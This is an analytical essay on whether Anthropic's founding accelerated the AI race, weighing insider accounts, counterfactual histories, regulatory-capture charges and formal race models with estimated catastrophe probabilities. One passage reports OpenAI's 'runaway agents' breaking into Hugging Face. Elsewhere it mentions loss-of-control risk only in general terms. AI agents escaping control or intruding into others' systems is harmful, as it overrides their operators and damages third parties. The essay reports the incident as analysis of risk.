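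But Hubinger's candour has not stopped Anthropic from training stronger models, and he still works there. The benefit of having worried people inside the company depends on what they would do later, while the models they help build already exist.

### Why staying ahead can look altruistic

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. His resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

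Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, gave a similar explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers continue because of "commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible rivals, as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Hubinger said that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and that the risk from present models was low.

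This is good evidence about motives, since it comes from people who were present, two of whom still have a stake in the company. It is weaker evidence about effects, because Coxon can report what his colleagues believed but is no better placed than anyone else to know how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic.

Zarkesh turns the same observation into an argument about how sincere people can end up racing. He thinks that Anthropic selects for altruism, and that immense care for the world drives Amodei. In his account that is where the trouble starts. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

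1. Anthropic's staff believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they would handle it more responsibly than their competitors.
2. If so, it is better for the world that Anthropic stays ahead.
3. Any safety measure that might cost Anthropic its position therefore seems to have a moral cost as well as a commercial one, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.
4. All of this depends on the competitors being worse. The more charitably Anthropic judges them, the harder its own acceleration is to defend.
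5. Anthropic and its staff therefore have an incentive to go on thinking badly of their competitors, especially of Altman and OpenAI.
6. An agreement to slow down requires trust between those same companies, so the belief that justified joining the race makes the race harder to end.

The third step fits Zarkesh's account, in which Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. He also mentions safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure.

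In November 2025, Samin drew a harsher conclusion from a similar pattern. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views would shift in all directions, but the shifts have consistently made the company behave more like its rivals. This inference is weaker than it looks, because circumstances have also moved in one direction. Models became stronger and rivals richer, and an honest company could respond by moving the same way several times. The pattern does show that sincerity is not much protection, because a series of concessions, each reasonable at the time, can take a company a long way from where it began.

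Steps four and five are the original part. Zarkesh describes the pressure as personal as well as institutional. He had been proud of his work and was deeply unsettled by the thought that it might have made the world worse. That thought became harder to dismiss the more he saw Anthropic's competitors share its worries. He did not realize how much of his thinking had been motivated reasoning until he left.

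Anthropic's staff have a motive for distrusting Altman, but their distrust may still be justified, and some of the founders worked for him for years. To show that the distrust is excessive, Zarkesh needs evidence about the rivals themselves. His best example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded figures at frontier companies. He calls this a real olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. He thinks it could be the start of a shared way of pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. He admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits OpenAI, and that perplexity loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

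The pattern in step six is older than Anthropic. The essayist points out that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership, and that the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI under Altman. Both times, people worried about safety supplied money or staff to the newcomer, which became one more company at the frontier. According to Hao, Amodei regularly said "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in company meetings.

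Zarkesh also applies the argument to China, blaming Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" for holding back international cooperation. This is the claim he supports least. A defender would say that Chinese companies and their government have their own reasons to compete, regardless of what an American company says about them. Distrust also hasn't prevented every agreement between the American companies, since Altman matched Amodei's commitment on outside evaluators soon after Amodei made it.

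Anthropic responded to calls to slow down in June 2026, saying that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone could be less safe if this let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls this kind of thinking circular and unfalsifiable. She quotes Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, who doubts that the first system to improve itself will leave all others behind, because he expects bottlenecks that take years to clear. If he is right, there is much less to gain by being first, and the altruistic case for staying ahead is much weaker, because it depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Racing is also most dangerous under that condition.

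Neither of the former employees thinks the race is unavoidable. Coxon called entering its final stage a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He was nevertheless optimistic about coordination, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He thought OpenAI's runaway agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, might serve as a warning shot and make American companies more willing to sign agreements on pacing. But he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

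Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He says it has recently made real sacrifices on its own by bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He does not ask Anthropic to close. He wants it to use its position, but thinks it can do so only if it questions the low opinion of others that helped it reach that position.

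### Better than its rivals and still harmful

Many defences of Anthropic compare it with OpenAI, and many critics would accept the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". In a LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed scoring each company's effect on the future per dollar it spends, with negative numbers for harm. Another guessed that if an average AI company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. He thought that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the company made things worse overall by adding to the competition.

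He was also far from sure of the ranking. He gave a significant probability, though less than half, to Anthropic being the worst company in its actual consequences, because its safety work might reassure people enough to prevent good regulation. A third participant said his uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, although all his numbers were negative. These are guesses about a quantity nobody can measure, but they are useful for showing what follows if something like them is true.

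One consequence is that size matters. At these rates a company that scores −75 and spends $2 billion does more damage than one that scores −100 and spends $1 billion, so Anthropic's growth could cancel its advantage in care. Another concerns the founding itself. Suppose the scores describe only what a dollar does directly, without allowing for what would have happened otherwise, and let *d* be the share of each Anthropic dollar that an average rival would have spent if Anthropic had not existed. Then:

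net effect per dollar = −75 + (100 × *d*)

If all of Anthropic's spending would have happened anyway at a typical competitor, *d* is 1 and the founding did good, at +25 per dollar. If all of it was extra, *d* is 0 and the result is −75 per dollar. The net effect is zero when *d* is three-quarters, so a defender of the founding who accepts these scores must believe that at least that share of the money would have gone to a typical competitor.

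Samin would reject even the 25-point advantage in the cases that worry him most. He asks what difference it makes whether OpenAI or Anthropic builds the system that kills everyone, and what good it does if Anthropic builds it a bit earlier. The advantage is real only if Anthropic's extra care would sometimes prevent the disaster.

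## The case that the net effect is small or cannot be known

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, but he does not claim that the investment did good. In reply to the September 2025 essay that accused Anthropic's researchers of speeding up AI, he wrote that he had tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest and did not find it "obviously better", though the difference might still become apparent. He is bothered by "sign uncertainty", not knowing whether an action's effect is good or bad. He says it comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute his donations, debates what to support.

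People who believe that other companies would have done whatever Anthropic did think the net effect of its founding is small. To defend this view, they have to show that rivals, investors and researchers would have filled the gap. Someone who is unsure whether the net effect is positive or negative may still think the founding changed a great deal. That position only requires showing that there are large effects on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

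A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that "Anthropic accelerated capabilities" was not enough to conclude that Anthropic had made the world worse, because one would also have to know how much it had accelerated alignment research and sensible policy. The participant asked whether a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier would have as much money for safety, as much research on models deliberately built to misbehave, or as much cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

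The logic is sound, since showing that Anthropic did some harm does not show that the harms outweigh the benefits. But it does not refute critics such as the essayist and Zarkesh, who have tried to weigh the two. The participant's comparison also omits the work that Anthropic's people would have done elsewhere, which Carlsmith said it should include.

### Whether the early money was replaceable

Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing them achieves little. The richer he is, the more he donates. And his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments do best. The third reason treats the investment as a hedge, but researchers will have less time to use the money if AI advances quickly.

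Tallinn thinks that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The founders might have got a better price for their shares. He guesses that they took his money because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy.

Other investors could plausibly have replaced those in Anthropic's first round, though other companies' fundraising is imperfect evidence of this. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised its money after ChatGPT had made investors eager. The second round is harder to replace, because Sam Bankman-Fried supplied about 86% of it, for non-voting shares, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023) reports that Google and Amazon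 had both invested by November 2023. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would therefore probably have survived, but been delayed or smaller for a year or so.

The early investors also gave Anthropic their approval, which was harder to replace than their money because a venture capitalist could not have vouched for the company in the same way to people worried about AI. Wei Dai, a longtime participant on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of plans he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. Tallinn concedes that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure.

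Another, more general objection to "someone else would have paid" is that if every potential investor reasons that the others will pay, they all pay, and their shared reasoning funds the company. Tallinn considers this fair criticism from the standpoint of functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way. Dai does not rely on this argument, because he doubts that different people's decisions are similar enough for the theory to apply.

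Even if every investor was replaceable, Anthropic could still have made a large difference, because people who had built GPT-3 were much scarcer than people with money.

### If the founders had stayed at OpenAI

In a *New York Times* report that Willison (2023) quotes, three people familiar with the events say that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They left after they failed. By this account, if the founders had stayed, they would have been working under a chief executive they had tried to remove.

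Other people at OpenAI tried to make it safer from the inside. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn cites half a dozen sources who say the team never got anything close to that. One of them said nobody had defined the promise, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The team published experiments in getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

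The board had tried to change OpenAI's leadership six months earlier. In October 2023 Helen Toner, one of the directors, co-wrote a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also says the four directors who fired him had all concluded they could not believe what he told them. They fired him on 17 November. According to Gizmodo, 738 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a petition saying they would leave unless he came back. He returned on 21 November, and three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats.

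While Altman was out, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei to replace him and raised the idea of merging with Anthropic. Dastin and Dugar's sources say Amodei declined both. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to The Information. Both accounts could be true if the interest faded quickly. Leaving OpenAI had brought Amodei closer to running it than working there had. But accepting might not have gained him much, since Altman had agreed to join Microsoft and most of the staff were threatening to leave.

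Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left the following year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He said those who left had been "individually giving up". Leike moved to Anthropic. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, though he left for Murati's company six months later, according to Obsolete. Early in 2026, OpenAI also broke up a seven-person team that promoted its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

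By then OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Critics have made much of the removal. The refusal of chips is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because a company can keep a word in a tax filing without acting on it.

OpenAI's leaders dispute this account. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman said that OpenAI would concentrate on rigorous testing of the models it was developing rather than on theories about future ones. This was a real disagreement about method as well as an excuse for closing a team. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined after the crisis, wrote that they found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

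Kahn's sources give some reason to think the founders would have changed some of this if they had stayed at OpenAI. They said that once Sutskever had gone, nobody on the Superalignment team had enough standing to win arguments over chips. Amodei had been head of research and had a loyal group around him, so he might have won some of those arguments. The board might also have held out longer in November 2023 if it could have offered the staff a respected successor from inside the company.

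But one of Kahn's sources said that the team had been short of chips from the beginning, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and a member of the board. If Sutskever could not get enough chips, Amodei might not have been able to either, especially after trying to remove Altman. The founders had also already lost the argument over releasing GPT-3. If they had stayed, they would probably have delayed OpenAI's drift away from safety but not prevented it.

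OpenAI's record after 2021 is partly a result of Anthropic's founders leaving. When they left in 2020 and 2021, OpenAI lost people who would have been allies for Leike and Kokotajlo, and Anthropic later gave discontented researchers somewhere to go. OpenAI might have been more careful if the founders had stayed, so critics of Anthropic can blame its founding for some of OpenAI's decline. Defenders can reply that Leike at least got to continue his work at Anthropic. Without Anthropic, there would be one fewer competitor, OpenAI would be stronger, and its safety researchers would have less chance of finding a similar job elsewhere.

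### If they had never sold a model

Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in early 2021, but he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does not sell models. OpenAI later let its evaluators test GPT-4 before release, though they could not retrain it. The evaluation group became METR, an independent organisation that tests models from several companies. This shows that people outside the frontier companies can do influential safety work, but that they depend on the access the companies give them.

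If the founders had done the same, the race would probably have been slower and safety work would have had less money. Leike complained at OpenAI that his team had too little computing power, and a small non-profit could hardly have offered him more. How the founding compares with that alternative therefore depends on whether safety researchers are shorter of time or money, which is disputed.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because some of the group might not have gone along with the alternative. Engineers who wanted to build large models could have stayed at OpenAI or moved to Google, where they would have continued working on capabilities outside a safety organisation. One LessWrong participant thinks that telling worried people to avoid capabilities work mainly leaves it to people who worry less, and slows it only slightly.

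### If they had joined Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei and Olah had previously worked at Google, which had more computing power than any start-up could buy. If they had returned there instead of founding Anthropic, their effect on the race would have depended on whether they could persuade Google to scale up language models sooner. They probably could not have, since even Jeff Dean, who ran AI research at Google, failed to persuade its executives to do this before ChatGPT came out.

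In this history, Google moves slowly until late 2022 and rapidly afterwards, with some of the people who built GPT-3 already on its staff. There is one fewer frontier company, but the founders have little power to stop a release. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Her concerns differed from the founders', but her case suggests that they should not have counted on persuading the company.

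### If the company had stayed behind the frontier

In the last alternative, the founders start Anthropic but always keep its models a step behind the best. This company would probably do most of the same safety research, because much of Anthropic's published work has used small models. It would probably also put less pressure on its rivals, but it would earn less and have less influence.

An Anthropic with weaker products might still have attracted safety researchers. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024), Lazzaro points out that Leike's new job at Anthropic sounded almost identical to his old one, and suggests that a company's commitment to safety had become a reason to work there. But Leike is only one researcher, and he also needed chips, which a company with weaker products would have found harder to afford.

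Unlike the other alternatives, this one was still available after 2021. If it would have been better, the mistake was a later decision to compete for first place, and the founding itself may have been sound.

The four alternative histories are not equally likely. The founders had failed to change OpenAI's leadership, and about fourteen people left within a short time, which suggests that they wanted to keep working together. They were therefore more likely to start a new organisation than to stay at OpenAI under Altman for years or take separate jobs at Google. This makes a research body and a company that stayed behind the frontier the most useful comparisons. Both are less flattering to Anthropic than the comparison with OpenAI that its defenders usually make.

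### What else was driving the race

The view that Anthropic's effect was small is most convincing for the first years of the race. Microsoft was backing OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the spending at Google. Meta was hiring too, and by 2024 companies were reportedly paying as much as $10 million for experienced AI researchers. Chinese companies had a large domestic market and their government's support, and cheaper chips made it easier for all these companies to train large models. Anthropic was still far too small in 2023 to have caused all this.

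By 2026 that argument is much weaker. In 2025 OpenAI earned roughly three times as much as Anthropic. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion and Anthropic's was over $19 billion. By June each company was releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. Another company might have taken Anthropic's customers, but it is hard to believe that a weaker rival would have put the same pressure on OpenAI.

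Other causes therefore explain why there was a race better than they explain its present speed. Their effects also cannot be added together, because the effect of removing one company depends on how many others are close behind the leader. Removing a company that looks important may barely change the leader's pace if several rivals are close, but may change it a great deal if that company is the only close one.

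### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

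Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks uses the term to accuse Anthropic of frightening governments into passing strict rules that it can easily follow and smaller competitors cannot. This mechanism does exist in other industries. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could close a start-up with ten employees.

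Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, though he starts from a different belief. He thinks that AI's supposed threat to humanity is overhyped. In 2024, when he was chief scientist at Meta, he was among the researchers who warned that focusing on it would produce laws that stifled innovation and punished developers, when governments should regulate how people use AI. His objection would stand even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. (Meta also had something to lose, since it released models for anyone to download.)

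*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, from The Decoder, reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, though his firm had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Dario Amodei gave his best answer before the quarrel, when he told KQED that he liked a California safety bill partly because it treated large and small companies differently, and said, "We don't want to stifle competition". A law that applies mainly to companies like Anthropic is a poor way to keep start-ups out.

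That reply is less complete for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Their developers can't enforce safeguards after release, so a strict rule on safeguards could hurt them badly without banning their models. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Anthropic did not. Amodei then wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. This answers the bluntest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants a ban, but a company can oppose a ban and still support rules that favour closed models.

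Amodei and Olah were writing about AI accidents in 2016, before the founders had a commercial interest in regulation, so it is unlikely that the founders invented the danger to protect Anthropic. The rules they favour could still reduce competition, because people can sincerely support a law that also helps them.

If Sacks is right, Anthropic's effect on the race is nearly the opposite of the one Zarkesh describes. The race would have fewer competitors and probably slower progress. Some people who fear the race would welcome that, but they would still have a reason to worry. Goldman notes that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem" after existential risk.

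The supposed strategy has shown little sign of working so far, since Anthropic still has strong rivals and Chinese companies are taking some of its customers with open-weight models. Baker, another critic quoted by Fortune, blames Amodei for turning the public against AI and says this has contributed to opposition to new data centres. If Baker is right, Amodei's warnings may be slowing the race in a way that Sacks's theory does not explain, because Anthropic needs data centres as much as its competitors do.

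## What an extra competitor does in models of a race

Researchers can remove a company from a mathematical model of a race and calculate what changes, but they can't rerun the past few years without Anthropic. The best-known model of this kind is older than OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines when teams competing to build the first powerful AI would skimp on precautions.

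Each team in their model has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

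A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival succeeding safely. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. They did this for three assumptions about what the teams know. Lower enmity reduces the risk under all three. So does a higher µ, because teams then usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes the winner. An extra team usually increases the risk. Putting *e* = 0.8 and µ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

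| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 58% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 69% |

The reason is easiest to see in the first row. A small cut in safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams there are fewer such cases, so the cut harms the team less. Adding a third team would leave the risk unchanged only if every team's enmity fell by a third.

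The second row has an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill matters enough, an extra team therefore makes disaster less likely. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.6%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity. At *e* = 1, private knowledge is at least as safe as public knowledge, but with less enmity and a low µ, public knowledge can be safer, as in the table.

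### Two teams that know each other's strength

The case with known capabilities is the most useful for thinking about Anthropic, and it is simple enough to derive. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*, and the leader has chosen safety *s*. To win, the follower has to choose safety below *s* − *d*. It can do one of two things:

- It can undercut the leader, choosing safety just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*.
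- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

Undercutting pays when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and they apply it to any number of teams, since the leader only has to worry about whoever is second. (Strictly, there are also less safe equilibria, because a follower that has given up does not care how little safety it chose. The formula gives the safest one, which is where teams would stop if they began fully safe and cut a little at a time.)

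With enmity *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses safety *s* = 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The follower could win with a safety of just under 0.1, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to it, so it gains nothing by winning that way. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125 and disaster becomes very likely. Halving enmity to 0.4 at this smaller lead doubles safety to 0.25. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured a company's enmity or its lead on this scale.

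### Adding a safety-minded company

In this formula, a newcomer can greatly reduce safety by taking second place, but it has no effect if it comes third. If the leader was 0.4 ahead and the newcomer arrives 0.1 behind it, safety drops from 0.5 to 0.125, whatever the newcomer's intentions.

The newcomer might also bring less enmity. Since *e* compares a rival's victory with a disaster, a team that is terrified of disaster should have a low *e* and be willing to let a careful rival win. But the model assumes that everyone knows how safe the leader is. If a follower with no enmity underestimates the leader's safety by more than *d*, it will undercut the leader, believing that it is making the world safer. Distrust like that between Anthropic's founders and Altman can therefore have the same effect as enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a two-player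 race, calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap" and traces it to players who hold different beliefs about safety or invest in it unequally.

Anthropic's defenders care most about the case in which a careful newcomer takes the lead. The formula is discouraging here, because the *e* in it is the follower's. The leader's own carefulness makes no difference, since every team in the model already wants as much safety as the race allows. Real companies may want less. An incumbent with a lead of 0.4 might choose a safety level of only 0.05 because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. A careful newcomer that overtook it by 0.1 could do better by holding safety at 0.1, since even a rival with no precautions cannot catch a leader whose safety is no greater than its lead. But if the incumbent would have chosen 0.5, the newcomer has made things much worse. The founders' case therefore depends on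 their low opinion of OpenAI being accurate.

A company that takes the lead also puts its rivals behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game are very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the finding fits the worry that a careful leader can make its rivals less careful.

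### Customers, staff and regulators

*Racing to the Precipice* models safety only as a disadvantage in the race. Carlsmith pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that many industries reward being first without a race to the bottom on safety. In pharmaceuticals, his example, market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised minimum safety standards enough to prevent one.

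Suppose good researchers and cautious customers prefer careful companies, and this gives every team back a share *b* of the speed it loses to safety. With this change to the formula, the leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/(*e*(1 − *b*)). If *b* is one half, safety at the smaller lead doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, the same gain as from halving enmity. If *b* reaches 1, careful companies are as fast as careless ones, and no team has a reason to cut safety. Amodei's story about recruits telling rival companies why they turned them down implies that *b* is large, but nobody knows its actual size.

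*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay for a safer model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it does not capture all the value its safety work creates.

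This supports the claim that customers reward safety, but it only weakly supports the case for Anthropic. The main model has only one AI supplier, so the helpful competition is between travel agencies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. An agency can tell when its chatbot embarrasses it, but it can't tell whether the next model is likely to escape human control, and it has little reason to pay to find out.

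*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes another way for companies to benefit one another: they can learn from a rival's experience. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release it later. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market and, because the firms' technologies are alike, gives both firms information about the danger. If tests are imprecise and one firm's experience is very informative about the other's product, each may wait for the other to go first, and too little gets released. If the advantage of going first is strong, both may release too early. Similar technology makes this more likely, because a firm whose own product turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so gains more from having released first.

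Companies founded by people from the same laboratory probably resemble one another more than most, which is a bad sign for Anthropic and OpenAI. Choi and colleagues' more hopeful result comes from a model in which firms can withdraw a product once it proves unsafe, which might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

Models of regulation disagree about the effect of minimum safety standards. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general technology, another develops it further, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A weak minimum can do more harm than good in this model. Tsoy adds competition between the businesses and bargaining over price, and finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise safety, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. We can't learn much from either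 result about a company that lobbies for rules, because neither model includes companies influencing the rules.

### Newer models of a catastrophic race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to end up worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

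This paper also contains the most encouraging result for a careful newcomer, which is that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, explains that a government project that put safety before speed could lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. In principle, a private firm should have the same effect, but only if it moves more slowly than its rivals and they believe it will stay slow. That is easier for a public project, which does not have to support itself by selling the best model.

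*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Faster progress on safety widens the range in which pacing can work, but firms can remain stuck in a race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. The safety research that Anthropic shares could therefore make restraint possible without bringing it about.

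Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier if firms counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else, as a safety-minded company presumably would. They do not ask whether such a company should enter, because their model always has two firms. Unlike *Racing to the Precipice*, they find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make it more afraid of losing. Companies that can observe and respond to each other may use the same knowledge to keep an agreement, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's openness about its models.

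### How much good an entrant would have to do

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper, is the most detailed attempt to quantify the effect of an extra company. (Gan used Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing.) The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize and increases the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

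More labs make each lab race harder for two reasons. Each one counts a smaller share of the danger it adds, and there are more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, while three would spend 50%. Gan reports these chances of catastrophe:

| Case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two labs | 53% |
| Three labs | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 81% |
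| Three labs, all spending 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| Three labs, safety research 1.5 times as productive | 59% |
| Three labs, safety research twice as productive | 44% |
| Any number of labs under a common speed limit | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other settings so that three labs would race at that speed. The differences between the rows are therefore more interesting than the levels, though they too depend on the settings. Gan also assumes that an extra lab adds danger only by making the labs go faster. If each lab instead brings its own danger, more labs still raise the total risk in the cases Gan calculated.

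According to the table, the arrival of a third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk. If its example led all three labs to spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, the risk would return almost exactly to its two-lab level. If it instead shared better safety methods, they would have to make everyone's safety research 1.5 to 2 times as productive to offset the added risk. These conditions are demanding, partly because labs respond to better safety by racing faster. In Gan's calculations, this response cancels 26% to 34% of the gain from more productive research.

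Restraint by one lab lowers the risk but leaves it high. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Small acts of restraint lead rivals to slow down only if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whoever wins. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. Below that, rivals speed up. This is less optimistic than the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that credible caution spreads.

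In Gan's model, the race would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. They would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This makes Anthropic's policy of generally keeping such findings to itself look worse. But the result requires every lab to publish everything immediately, and a company that published alone would mostly help its rivals. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors.

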